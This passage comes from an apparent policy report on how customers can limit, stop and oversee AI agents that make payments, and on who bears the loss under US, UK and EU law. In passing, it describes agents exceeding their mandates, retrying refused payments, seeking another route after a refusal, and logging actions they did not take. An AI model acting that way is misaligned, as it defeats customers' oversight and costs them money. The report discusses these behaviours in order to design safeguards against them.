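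Each of these tokens is hard to misuse, but none of them tracks the agent's total spending. An agent could make 33 purchases of £180 with 33 tokens and stay within the limit on each. This matters little while the customer approves every purchase, as OpenAI assumes in its design. An agent that buys without asking needs a cap on total spending, set outside the tokens.

Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token specific to one agent. The issuer can therefore refuse the agent's payments without blocking the customer's own. The limits a customer can set depend on what the issuer and the agent's app offer.

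Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent that reached Britain on 24 November 2026, uses the customer's bank card. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) notes that a card number given to an agent has no built-in spending limit, although Meta says Muse asks for approval before completing a purchase. Customers can set a limit by using a virtual card, if their bank issues virtual cards with separate limits.

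A few days before that launch, an agent bought pizzas from Papa John's in a test at the FCA, using Lloyds Bank and the payment firm TrueLayer. According to Media Drum World, the agent worked under a mandate agreed with Lloyds that capped spending per transaction and per month, and it received none of the account's security details.

That arrangement resembles a variable recurring payment, a British open banking permission that lets a regulated provider take varying amounts from an account. The customer agrees to a payee, a maximum per payment and a maximum per period, and authenticates once with the bank. The bank then refuses anything outside those limits. Large British banks must support these permissions for moving money between a customer's own accounts, but using them to pay businesses depends on commercial agreements. Reading an account requires a separate consent, which the customer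 must reconfirm with the provider every 90 days.

Programmable wallets hold digital money and enforce rules that the owner sets in software. *Agentic checkout* documents one that fetches the basket directly from the merchant, ignoring the agent's description, and checks the product categories, the price of each item, the total and the merchant's web address. A parent could use such a wallet to let an agent buy groceries but not wine from the same supermarket.

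| Arrangement | Who refuses a payment outside the limits | Where the customer changes the limits |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Credential supplier or card network for spending, merchant for items | Usually the agent's app, by approving a new mandate |
| OpenAI and Stripe token | Payment company that issued the token | No standing limit to change; the customer declines the next purchase |
| Visa or Mastercard agent token | Card issuer and network | The agent's app or the issuer's, depending on the product |
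| Ordinary card number | Issuer, for the whole card | The issuer's app |
| Variable recurring payment | Customer's bank | A new consent through the provider, authenticated at the bank |
| Programmable wallet | Wallet software | The wallet |

In several of these arrangements, one company enforces the limit and another runs the screen where the customer changes it. The second company then has to send any new limit to the first, with the same delays as a revocation. A customer who has fallen out with the agent provider also still depends on that provider's app to change the limit. For bank payments, the bank's own app is the better place for the control, because the bank checks the payments against the limit.

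### Quick to narrow, slow to widen

Narrowing an agent's mandate should be easier than widening it, because a wrongly narrowed mandate usually causes a late bill, while a wrongly widened one can empty the account. Narrowing should take one or two taps and apply to the next payment. Widening should require the customer to authenticate again, even if they are already logged in, because the person holding the phone may not be the customer.

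Authentication stops a thief with an unlocked phone, provided the check uses something other than the phone's own passcode. It does little against a scammer talking the customer through the steps, or a controlling partner standing beside them, because the customer will pass the check. A delay and a warning help more in those cases. Under Britain's online gambling rules, for example, a customer who raises a deposit limit must wait 24 hours and then confirm the request.

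A waiting period would be irritating if the boiler broke and the repair cost more than the agent could pay, but the customer could still pay the plumber directly. The delay restricts only payments the agent makes unattended. It won't stop a scammer from persuading the customer to make a direct payment, but it does prevent the scammer from using a single conversation to set up payments that continue after the call ends.

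Present systems mostly treat tightening an agent's permissions the same way as loosening them. EU authentication rules apply when a customer creates or amends a list of trusted payees, whether the customer adds or removes a name. Lowering the limit on a variable recurring payment normally requires a new consent, and lowering a limit in AP2 requires a newly signed mandate. Banks could get round this by adding their own limit, which the customer could lower at any time. The agent would then be bound by the lower of the two limits.

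It can be hard to tell whether a change narrows or widens an agent's mandate. A customer might cut the monthly cap from £800 to £500 and add a payee in the same step. The total is smaller, but the agent can now send money somewhere new. A safe test is to count a change as a narrowing only if the old mandate would have allowed every series of payments that the new one allows. Setting a later expiry date fails this test, and so does removing an approval step.

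### Does earlier spending count?

Lowering a cap can increase the loss, depending on how the bank counts. In the running example, each payment is £180. The agent takes £5,940 overnight if only the balance stops it, and £720 under the £800 cap.

Suppose the customer changes the cap at 22:15, after the agent has made two payments totalling £360. If earlier spending counts towards the new cap, the agent can make (*C* − *S*)/*p* further payments, rounded down and never below zero, where *C* is the new cap, *S* is the amount already spent and *p* is the size of each payment. If the counter restarts, the agent can make *C*/*p* further payments, rounded down.

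| New cap at 22:15 | Total loss if earlier spending counts | Total loss if the counter restarts |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | £360 | £540 |
| £600 | £540 | £900 |
| £800, saved again unchanged | £720 | £1,080 |

With a £300 cap, no more payments go out if the earlier £360 counts towards it, but one more goes out if the counter restarts. A restart is worse with a £600 cap, because a customer who lowers the limit from £800 to £600 then loses £900, £180 more than if they had kept the £800 limit.

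AP2 counts spending separately for each mandate, so the count restarts at zero under a replacement mandate. The old mandate also stays valid until it expires, unless someone withdraws it. If the customer signs a £300 mandate at 22:15 and the £800 one remains active, the agent can make two more payments under the old mandate and one under the new, for a total of £900. AP2 says the shopping agent should provide a way to manage active mandates, but it does not cover managing them from a separate wallet or banking app. A provider should cancel the old mandate first and carry its spending over to the new one.

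Stablecoin allowances have a similar problem. The token's software usually stores the amount the agent may still spend, so setting it to £300 after the agent has spent £360 permits one more payment. The change also takes time to reach the blockchain. If the agent makes two payments in the meantime, it can use the new allowance for a third, again bringing the total to £900. Ethereum's token standard therefore advises apps to set an allowance to zero before setting it to a new amount. The owner can then check what the agent has spent before granting more.

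### Actions begun under the old permission

A cap has to count in-flight payments as well as completed ones. Suppose an agent starts two £180 payments, and the customer lowers the cap to £400 at 22:15, when the first has completed and the bank doesn't yet know the result of the second. If the bank counts only completed payments, £220 remains under the cap, so it allows another £180 payment at 22:20. If the second payment then completes, the total is £540. If the bank instead treats the second payment as spent, only £40 remains, so it blocks the third. It can release the reserved £180 later if the second payment failed.

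A bank needs to check an agent's scheduled payments against the customer's mandate when the agent sets them up and again on the day they fall due. Otherwise, it could keep applying an old mandate for weeks after the customer has changed it.

Contracts the agent has already signed are harder to undo. If it has signed the customer up for a 12-month phone plan at £30 a month, removing the phone company from the payee list stops the payments, but the customer still owes the money. The screen for changing permissions should list such commitments so that the customer can cancel them or pay another way.

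Raising a limit can release payments that the bank has already refused. Suppose the £800 cap stopped the agent after it had spent £720, but the agent kept retrying a £180 payment through the night. In the morning, the customer, unaware of what has happened, raises the cap to £1,000 to cover a car repair. The new cap leaves £280 available, so the next retry sends £180 to the wrong payee. A refusal should therefore be final for that payment, and the customer should see recent refusals before raising a limit.

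### Joint accounts and carers

Many joint accounts let either partner give instructions alone, so one could let an agent spend money that belongs to both. It seems fair to let either partner stop the agent or reduce its powers, but to require both to approve an increase. Couples who find this tedious could agree on an amount below which one approval is enough.

However, narrowing an agent's permissions can cause harm if a controlling partner lowers the cap on the agent that buys the other's food or pays their phone bill. The legal definition of domestic abuse in England and Wales includes economic abuse of this kind. Restricting an agent should therefore never restrict the other partner's own card or transfers. The bank would normally tell both account holders about a change, but an alert can put someone in danger if they have just removed an abusive partner's agent. Banks need to let that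 person speak to trained staff before the alert goes out.

A customer can sign a third-party mandate that lets a carer, such as a relative, operate the account, but it normally ends if the customer loses mental capacity. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney continues after that point. An agent that the customer set up years earlier could also keep running, without anyone checking whether its instructions still make sense. An expiry date on the agent's permissions would require someone with legal authority to renew them or let them lapse. The bank should warn that person well before the date, because a lapse could leave bills unpaid.

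A carer who buys groceries needs permission to spend a weekly amount at a few shops. They should be able to stop the agent in an emergency but not raise its spending limit. An attorney may need to do both, using their own login. If they use the customer's passcode instead, the bank can't tell afterwards who made a change.

### Product updates

The agent provider can also widen an agent's powers. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse can access bank account balances, investment holdings and mortgage information in the United States but not in Britain. Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Someone who installed Muse for shopping may later have an app that could also read their bank statements.

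Connecting a bank account through open banking would at least require the customer to authenticate with the bank, which is hard to do by accident. Updates that extend access the customer has already given are a bigger worry. For instance, after an update, a shopping agent with a stored card might stop asking for approval on small orders without needing any new credential.

According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), an update that adds access to new data, allows a new type of action or reduces human oversight can change the legal position even when the product's purpose stays the same. The UK's digital regulators told ministers in a letter on 16 November that they expected firms to assess later product changes as well as the original launch. Legal 500 recommends that businesses using another company's agent write such triggers into the contract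 and agree who can suspend a feature, what happens to actions in progress and when the feature can return. The same triggers would work for consumers, who rarely get to negotiate a contract.

Meta has also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme will let the regulator examine the technology and users' experience as the product develops. The monitoring may reveal a troublesome update, but it doesn't let individual customers refuse one.

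Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a bank can propose new contract terms with two months' notice and, if the contract allows it, treat a customer who doesn't object as having agreed. A provider that used this process to widen an agent's mandate would seem to have a weak case for the payments themselves, which need the customer's consent. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the new EU payment rules was more explicit and would have barred payment companies from unilaterally raising an agreed spending limit.

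UK consumer law requires a business to get a customer's express agreement before charging for an optional extra. Lewis Silkin's *Deal Or No Deal?* (2026) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the retailer Appliances Direct £1.2 million, partly for automatically opting customers into paid services such as installation. The company must also refund about £432,000, an average of £25 each, which implies around 17,000 customers. The rule wouldn't obviously cover a free update that lets an agent spend more, although the customer could lose far more than £25.

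The safest approach is to leave every new power off until the customer turns it on. AP2 similarly requires companies to match the exact version of a mandate's format, so a later format can't silently change what an old mandate means. Neither measure deals with an agent that becomes able to do more under a vague permission. If a customer allowed an agent to "manage subscriptions" when it could only cancel them, the next version may be able to start new ones under the same words. A mandate that lists each action separately avoids this.

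### What regulators told users in November 2026

The ICO and the CMA published joint advice for users on the day Muse launched in Britain. According to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), users should look for the settings that control when an agent needs approval, and can start with the most limited mode. They should also find out what information and tools the agent wants to use, and whether a permission covers a single task or continues afterwards. The regulators advise checking these settings regularly and remind users that they don't have to connect every account an agent suggests.

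For payments, the most useful question is probably whether the permission is one-off or ongoing. A person who lets an agent pay for one train ticket may not realise that it can still use the card for the next. But users can act on the advice only if the product tells them which kind of permission they are granting, and Malcolm acknowledges that transparency may be difficult where people don't know the risks of the permissions they grant. The ICO plans to publish guidance for organisations in spring 2027.

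Singapore's advice was stricter. UA.News' *Singapore authorities warn of risks of personal AI agents* reports that three government agencies told users on 6 November not to give personal agents any access to bank accounts or credit card details. Following this advice would rule out using an autonomous financial agent, whereas the British regulators assume that people will use agents and should limit them.

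The Singapore agencies also recommend changing permissions in an app's settings rather than relying solely on a chat command, which is only an instruction to the agent. A setting is better only if something outside the agent enforces it, and customers usually can't tell from the screen whether that happens.

### The burden of detailed settings

Someone who uses an agent for bills, groceries, savings and travel would face 32 choices if each task had the eight fields in the table above. Few people would work through them carefully, and those who gave up might accept whatever the app suggested. On this view, detailed control mainly protects the provider, which can point to a setting the customer could have changed.

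Good defaults remove much of this work. The household agent could start with no approved payees and ask the customer the first time each bill arrives. A family with ten regular bills would answer ten questions, mostly in the first month, and then no more until a company changed its account details or sent an unusually large bill. This takes little effort and would stop the misread bill before any money leaves, provided the customer reads the questions.

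People seem to want different defaults for different tasks. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. By default, an agent could compare prices without asking but get the customer's approval before it buys.

A provider that earns money from each purchase has a reason to set a template's limits high. Uniform limits also help fraudsters, who would soon learn to ask for £195 if every standard mandate allowed payments under £200. A template built for a salaried couple will not suit a carer or someone whose income varies from week to week.

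A bank could answer most of these objections by suggesting limits based on the customer's own records. If the household's bills came to £610 in its most expensive month last year, the bank might propose a cap of £650 instead of £800, which would cut the loss on the misread bill from £720 to £540. An annual insurance premium would exceed the cap, but the customer would only have to approve it once a year. The customer would see a short list of familiar companies and one monthly figure, and could open the other settings if something looked wrong.

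## Do customers notice problems and use the controls they have?

Asking customers to approve each new payee protects them only if they read the prompt and refuse when the payee is wrong. People say in surveys that they want to be asked, but in experiments they often approve actions they never requested, while feeling in control.

### What people say they want

Much of the British evidence comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey that the consultancy Yonder ran for the Mills Review. In April 2026, Yonder questioned 5,026 people online, all with a day-to-day bank account. Each person read three versions of one financial task, each giving the AI more freedom than the last. While 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that only made recommendations, this fell to 30% for one that asked permission before each action and 20% for one that acted alone on preset instructions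 or goals. Everyone read the versions in that order, so part of the drop may come from the contrast with the previous, less autonomous version.

Willingness also depended on the task. Of the respondents, 24% would let an AI manage their insurance without asking, and the same share would use one that only watched their bank accounts and suggested what to do. Only 16% would let an AI move money between their accounts unsupervised, so an agent that pays bills is probably among the less popular kinds.

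Sixty-seven percent of respondents were highly concerned that AI in financial services would leave them unprotected if something went wrong, but only 40% knew that investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool comes with no formal recourse. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed that a complaint route existed, compared with 21% of the whole sample.

Eight focus groups that FCA researchers held in London and Leeds in March 2026 support the same conclusion. Mills reports that participants generally wanted AI to assist them rather than act independently, and that many assumed safeguards were already in place. People who assume this have less reason to look for a stop button before they need one.

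The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA, the ICO, the CMA and the communications regulator Ofcom, published a report on consumers and AI in late 2026. In one survey it cites, 60% said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake, though they could only do so if they noticed the mistake. This figure and the earlier one on trust in placing orders come from Lewis Silkin's summary, which doesn't give the pollster or the sample for either.

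In most commercial surveys, respondents want to keep the final say, but many of the companies that pay for these surveys sell identity checks or payment services.

- YouGov polled UK adults for the payment company GoCardless in November. According to GoCardless' *Black Friday*, 13% were likely to let an AI make a payment for them in the next year, and 37% would want to approve every transaction an agent made.
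- The identity company Signicat found that 19% of European consumers would trust AI with a small purchase and 8% with a large one, according to IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026).
- In the United States, interest in letting AI manage money directly fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026. PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt* draws on 31,447 responses over 13 monthly surveys.

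Experian's *More than Half of Consumers are Comfortable with AI Agents* reports that 54% of the 6,247 credit-active consumers Forrester surveyed in 13 markets were happy for an agent to apply for credit. But only 23% would let it act under rules agreed beforehand, and 5% would give it full autonomy. Most of the support seems to be for an agent that fills in the form and then asks for approval.

### What people do when the agent asks

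*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well asking users for permission works. In the study, 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

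One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer had flagged, which included all seven extra ones. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about everything | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
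| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Extra actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Of the three groups, the people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the agent asked, refusing only 66 of 199 prompts. Their "never" rules stopped all 31 of the extra actions they covered. All three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

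Some of those approvals were probably sensible. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the gap between that group and the AI-reviewer group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

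In Yan's study, the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of extras. This doesn't support the simple version of the common theory that people approve carelessly because they get too many prompts. But 18 prompts in one sitting can't reproduce the effect of months of an agent being right.

The evidence on longer use comes mainly from programmers. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose steadily with experience. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's interpretation is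 that users switch from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong.

That strategy suits a programmer who is watching the work and can often undo it. A customer whose agent pays bills at 22:00 is usually doing something else and can't undo an instant transfer. The figures also compare newer users with people who kept using the product, and those people may have been more confident from the start.

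Other coding research shows how approval can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports only cover cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If a banking app relaxed its checks because a customer kept approving requests, it might therefore be doing so for someone who had stopped paying attention.

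### Reading the record afterwards

A customer who doesn't approve payments one by one can still check a log of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this with an agent that carries out tasks on websites. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, people used the existing log, which listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

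In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned log that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the old log. These estimates are rough because the study had few participants, but a tidy log could plausibly make a customer more confident in a wrong payment.

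In the first study, an agent handling a pizza order logged that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket on the website held only two. Because an agent's log is its own account of what it did, it can be wrong. For payments, the customer therefore needs the bank's own record, ideally next to a copy of the bill.

Experience with the subject doesn't seem to ensure that people notice an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing them, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault. Similarly, a glance at a bank balance can show that there is enough money left, but not that the electricity payment went to the wrong company.

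### Which payments should trigger an alert?

Every control the customer operates works only after they notice a problem. Without an enforced limit, a customer who sleeps through the misread bill loses nearly everything in the account, however fast the stop button works.

Smaller mistakes can last much longer. Suppose an agent misreads a new phone tariff and pays £55 a month instead of the usual £40. The customer may first see the error on a statement weeks later, where it looks like a plausible payment to a familiar company. After a year they have lost £180, as much as one payment from the misread bill. The table compares four alerts on both faults, assuming the agent pays by instant transfer.

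| Alert when | Misread bill, £180 every ten minutes | Phone bill, £15 too high each month |
|---|---|---|
| A payment exceeds £200 | Never | Never |
| The day's payments exceed £500 | At 22:20, after £540 has gone | Never, unless other payments are large |
| The payee is new or the bill is 25% higher than the last | At the first payment | In the first month only |
| The payment is hard to reverse | At every payment | Every month, along with most other bills |

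Alerts based on amount are easy to understand, but they miss any error that looks like an ordinary bill. Alerts based on novelty catch both faults early, but they soon stop if the mistake is repeated. By the second month, a £55 phone bill is no longer new. Comparing each bill with the average for the past year would keep the alert going for longer.

So many payments are irreversible that irreversibility is a poor reason to send an alert, but it is a good way to decide whether to send one before or after the payment. An alert sent after an instant transfer to a stranger can only help the customer limit further losses and start a dispute, so the bank should hold that payment until the customer replies. It can pay a familiar bill on time and notify the customer afterwards.

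The number of alerts also matters. If the agent makes 40 payments a month and gets one wrong in a year, alerting the customer to every payment means 480 messages a year, only one of which concerns a mistake. If only novel payments trigger alerts, and there are three a month, the customer gets 36 a year. A customer could read that many carefully, although Yan's experiment doesn't show that people would.

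In *Message Received?* (2015), an older study of real bank accounts, the FCA researchers Hunt, Kelly and Garavito found that customers who signed up for both text alerts and a mobile banking app paid 24% less in unarranged overdraft charges. Annual summaries had no measurable effect. Prompt messages can evidently change what people do with their money. But customers already understand the balance in an overdraft alert, so acting on it is easier than spotting an agent's mistake in a bill they haven't read.

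### Customers who may find this harder

In a survey of 2,026 US adults for the fraud prevention company SEON, 43% lacked confidence in judging whether an agent's request was legitimate. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports the figure as 61% for Baby Boomers and 28% for Millennials. Older customers wouldn't necessarily approve more bad payments, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident and still missed defects. A hesitant customer may refuse more requests, which would protect their money but leave some bills unpaid.

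Overconfidence may be the greater danger. Yonder identified a group of regular AI users, 21% of consumers, who trust AI to avoid misleading them or to admit when it doesn't know something. Of this group, 51% would be likely to use an autonomous agent for their finances, compared with 21% of more sceptical regular users. They were also about twice as likely to think they could complain if AI advice went wrong. Financially vulnerable people, who can least afford a wrong payment, were also more willing than average to use an agent, at 28%.

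Delegating a task to an agent may make people less wary. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that people who receive an unexpected message ask whether it is safe, but once they have given an agent a job, they ask whether the job is done. Fraudsters can exploit this by feeding false information to the agent, which then passes it to the customer as part of its work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them.

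Alerts can be hard for disabled customers to use. A blind customer may not be able to use a prompt that a screen reader can't read, and someone who processes information slowly may lose the chance to refuse if the prompt disappears after 30 seconds. A person with memory problems may approve the same bill twice. Banks should let customers choose how alerts reach them and have copies sent to a trusted relative. Some customers will also need to talk to a person. None of the surveys or experiments here measures how disabled customers cope with an agent's alerts, and Yonder's online panel leaves out people who don't use the internet.

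### Designing for a customer who isn't watching

The results favour setting firm limits over asking customers frequent questions. The bank should ask only about things that a fixed rule can't settle, such as a new payee.

The wording of the approval prompt also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* adds that customers may need information beyond the action itself to judge it. For example, a fourth £180 payment looks harmless if the customer can't see the other three. A useful prompt might read: "Pay £180 to a company you have never paid? Your last electricity bill was £95 and went to a different account. You cannot recall this payment." If the customer refuses, the bank has to enforce the refusal, because agents often look for another way to finish a task.

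It is uncertain how much these measures would save a real household. The experiments used simulated purchases, web searches and programming, and none put a participant's own money at risk. People might check more carefully when the money is theirs. They might also stop checking after the agent has paid 200 bills correctly, but a session lasting a few minutes is too short to test this.

A bank could test whether customers notice problems by running a trial in which they agree to receive occasional fake errors, such as a request to pay a company that doesn't exist, and counting how many they refuse each month. If customers caught six in ten, as Yan's first group did, the bank would know that they miss four in ten despite approval prompts, and could judge how much it needs its spending caps.

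## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment the customer did not want?

When an agent sends £180 to the wrong place, the law divides the loss differently depending on why it happened. Most disputes fall into five cases.

1. The agent obeyed the mandate but chose badly. In an example from a law firm's article on Mondaq, it books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves the traveller one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags.
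2. The agent exceeded the mandate, for instance by paying a company that was not on the payee list.
3. A fraudster deceived the agent, perhaps with a false invoice.
4. A thief stole the agent's credential and made the payment without the agent.
5. The agent paid after the customer had stopped it.

The misread bill falls under the second case if the mandate names the companies the agent may pay. If the mandate allows only "household bills", the provider can argue that the agent stayed within it but made a poor choice. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* (2026) points out that theft is the easy case, and that the harder disputes depend on what the customer authorised and who can prove it.

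The table shows how the loss is divided between the customer and the bank or card issuer. A customer who can't recover the money from the bank may still have a claim against the agent provider.

| Case | US bank account (Regulation E) | US credit card (Regulation Z) | US business payment or wire (UCC Article 4A) | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed but chose badly | Customer | Customer, unless the goods are wrong or never arrive | Customer | Customer | Customer |
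| Exceeded the mandate | Customer, until the bank has notice | Usually the customer, until the issuer has notice | Usually the customer, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | Unsettled; bank if the payment fell outside the customer's consent | As in the UK |
| Deceived by a fraudster | Probably the customer | Unsettled | Usually the customer | Unsettled | Unsettled, with fewer rights for deceived payers |
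| Credential stolen | Bank, apart from $50 if the customer reports promptly | Issuer, apart from $50 at most | Depends on where the thief got it | Bank, apart from £35 at most, barring fraud or gross negligence | Bank, apart from €50 at most, with the same exceptions |
| Paid after the stop | Bank once it has notice | Issuer once it has notice | Bank, if the notice arrived in time to act on | Bank once it has notice; otherwise unsettled | As in the UK |

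### American bank accounts

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from American consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access. The exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official comments give the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until the bank has been told.

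Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is not obviously either, but this doesn't seem to help the customer. If the agent is a tool, the customer started the transfer, so it can't be unauthorised. If the agent provider started it, the exclusion applies because the provider is an organisation to which the customer gave access. The article on Mondaq likewise describes the position between customer and bank as largely settled, with the main uncertainty in disputes between customer and provider.

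Under the comments in CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who writes a PIN on a debit card keeps the usual protection if a thief uses the card, because negligence cannot increase liability. Oddly, a consumer who carefully chooses an agent and gives it access has no such protection when the agent exceeds its mandate.

The customer is much better protected when the agent's credential is stolen. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker steals account details from a company the consumer had shared them with, and the same reasoning should apply to a hacked agent provider. For a lost or stolen card or other means of access, the customer is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss. After that, their liability can rise to $500. If a statement shows an unauthorised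 transfer and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, their liability is unlimited for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. A bank can't increase these amounts by contract.

A bank that supplies its own agent may have a weaker defence. The official comments relieve consumers of liability for mistaken transfers by a bank's employees, and a customer could argue that the same rule should cover the bank's software. The bank must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, but it may argue that it sent exactly what the agent ordered.

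### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z limits an American cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a use is authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the cardholder expressly allowed. Implied authority covers what reasonably goes with that permission, such as paying the delivery charge on an approved purchase. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that the user may act, even if the cardholder privately told the user not to. Whether authority exists depends on state law, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*.

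In *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc*, Newman (1991) applied these ideas to a company that had given a pilot a card for buying jet fuel. The pilot charged about $89,000 for charter flights, which the company said the card was not meant to cover. Writing for a federal appeals court, Newman held the company liable because the fuel sellers had no sign that these flights were different. The company argued that the issuer knew about the restriction, but Newman found it unrealistic to expect an issuer to tell every merchant about every cardholder's private limits; the company should have cancelled the card.

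That reasoning is weaker when an agent pays with its own token, because the issuer can recognise the token and refuse the payment without telling the merchant anything. But a court may not see it that way. Under the CFPB's comment, the cardholder's liability ends when they tell the issuer that a person's use of the card is no longer authorised. Telling the issuer that an agent's cap is now $300 may not have the same effect.

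Paying the card bill can create apparent authority. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc* (2004), an accounting manager had obtained a company card without permission, charged about $133,000 of personal spending to it, and paid the bills with company cheques. The appeals court held that the company had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying the itemised bills, not by failing to read its statements.

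An agent that both shops with a credit card and pays the card bill would do both of the accounting manager's jobs. The customer might never look at a statement, yet the issuer would receive full payment every month. The court suggested that automatic payment by a bank might be different, because the cardholder may not have seen the charges. Even so, it is safer not to let the agent pay the card bill.

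Customers have more protection against an agent's bad purchase when it pays by credit card than when it pays by bank transfer. According to the article on Mondaq, Regulation Z lets a consumer dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. A customer who simply dislikes what the agent bought therefore has a reason to describe it as a delivery problem.

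### American business payments and wires

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every US state has adopted, covers wire transfers and most business payments between bank accounts. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment order binds the customer if they authorised it or if agency law makes them responsible for it. If the customer and bank have agreed on a security procedure, an unauthorised order that passes it can also bind the customer. The Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* requires the procedure to be commercially reasonable and the bank to prove that it followed the procedure in good faith.

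Suppose a small firm gives its agent a signing key, and the bank's procedure is to check the signature. If the agent pays the wrong supplier with a valid signature, the firm bears the loss.

If a thief uses the key, the firm can recover the money by proving that the thief did not get access through someone it had entrusted with payments or from a source it controlled. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, it doesn't matter whether the firm was at fault, so the firm bears the loss if the key is stolen from its own server. It is less clear who bears the loss if the key is stolen from the agent provider, since the firm chose the provider but doesn't run its computers.

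Under Article 4A, a business can instruct its bank in writing to accept only certain payments, such as those under $1,000. If the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act on the instruction, it can't enforce a payment order that breaks it. A partial limit can therefore shift the loss to the bank, which was not possible for the fuel card in Newman's case.

### Consent in Britain and the EU

Under British and EU law, who bears the loss depends on whether the customer consented to the payment, and giving an agent access does not automatically settle that. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, although they can consent to a series of payments in advance. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer whose agent paid a company the mandate did not cover can argue that they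 never consented to that payment.

The bank can fairly reply that the customer agreed a procedure for giving consent and the agent followed it. It can also fairly reply that it sent the money to the account number in the order, which the regulations treat as correct execution even if the customer meant to pay someone else. In February 2026, Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* noted that there was no specific guidance on liability when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misunderstands the customer.

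The customer's argument is strongest when the bank recorded the limit. If the customer agreed an £800 cap with the bank, the bank will struggle to argue that the customer consented to a payment above it. If the cap existed only in the agent provider's app, the bank can reply that it could not have known about it.

English law restricts how far a bank can rely on a human agent. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank with reasonable grounds to believe an agent is trying to defraud its customer must check with the customer before paying. This rule would rarely help when a software agent misreads a bill, because the agent isn't trying to defraud anyone and the payment looks ordinary.

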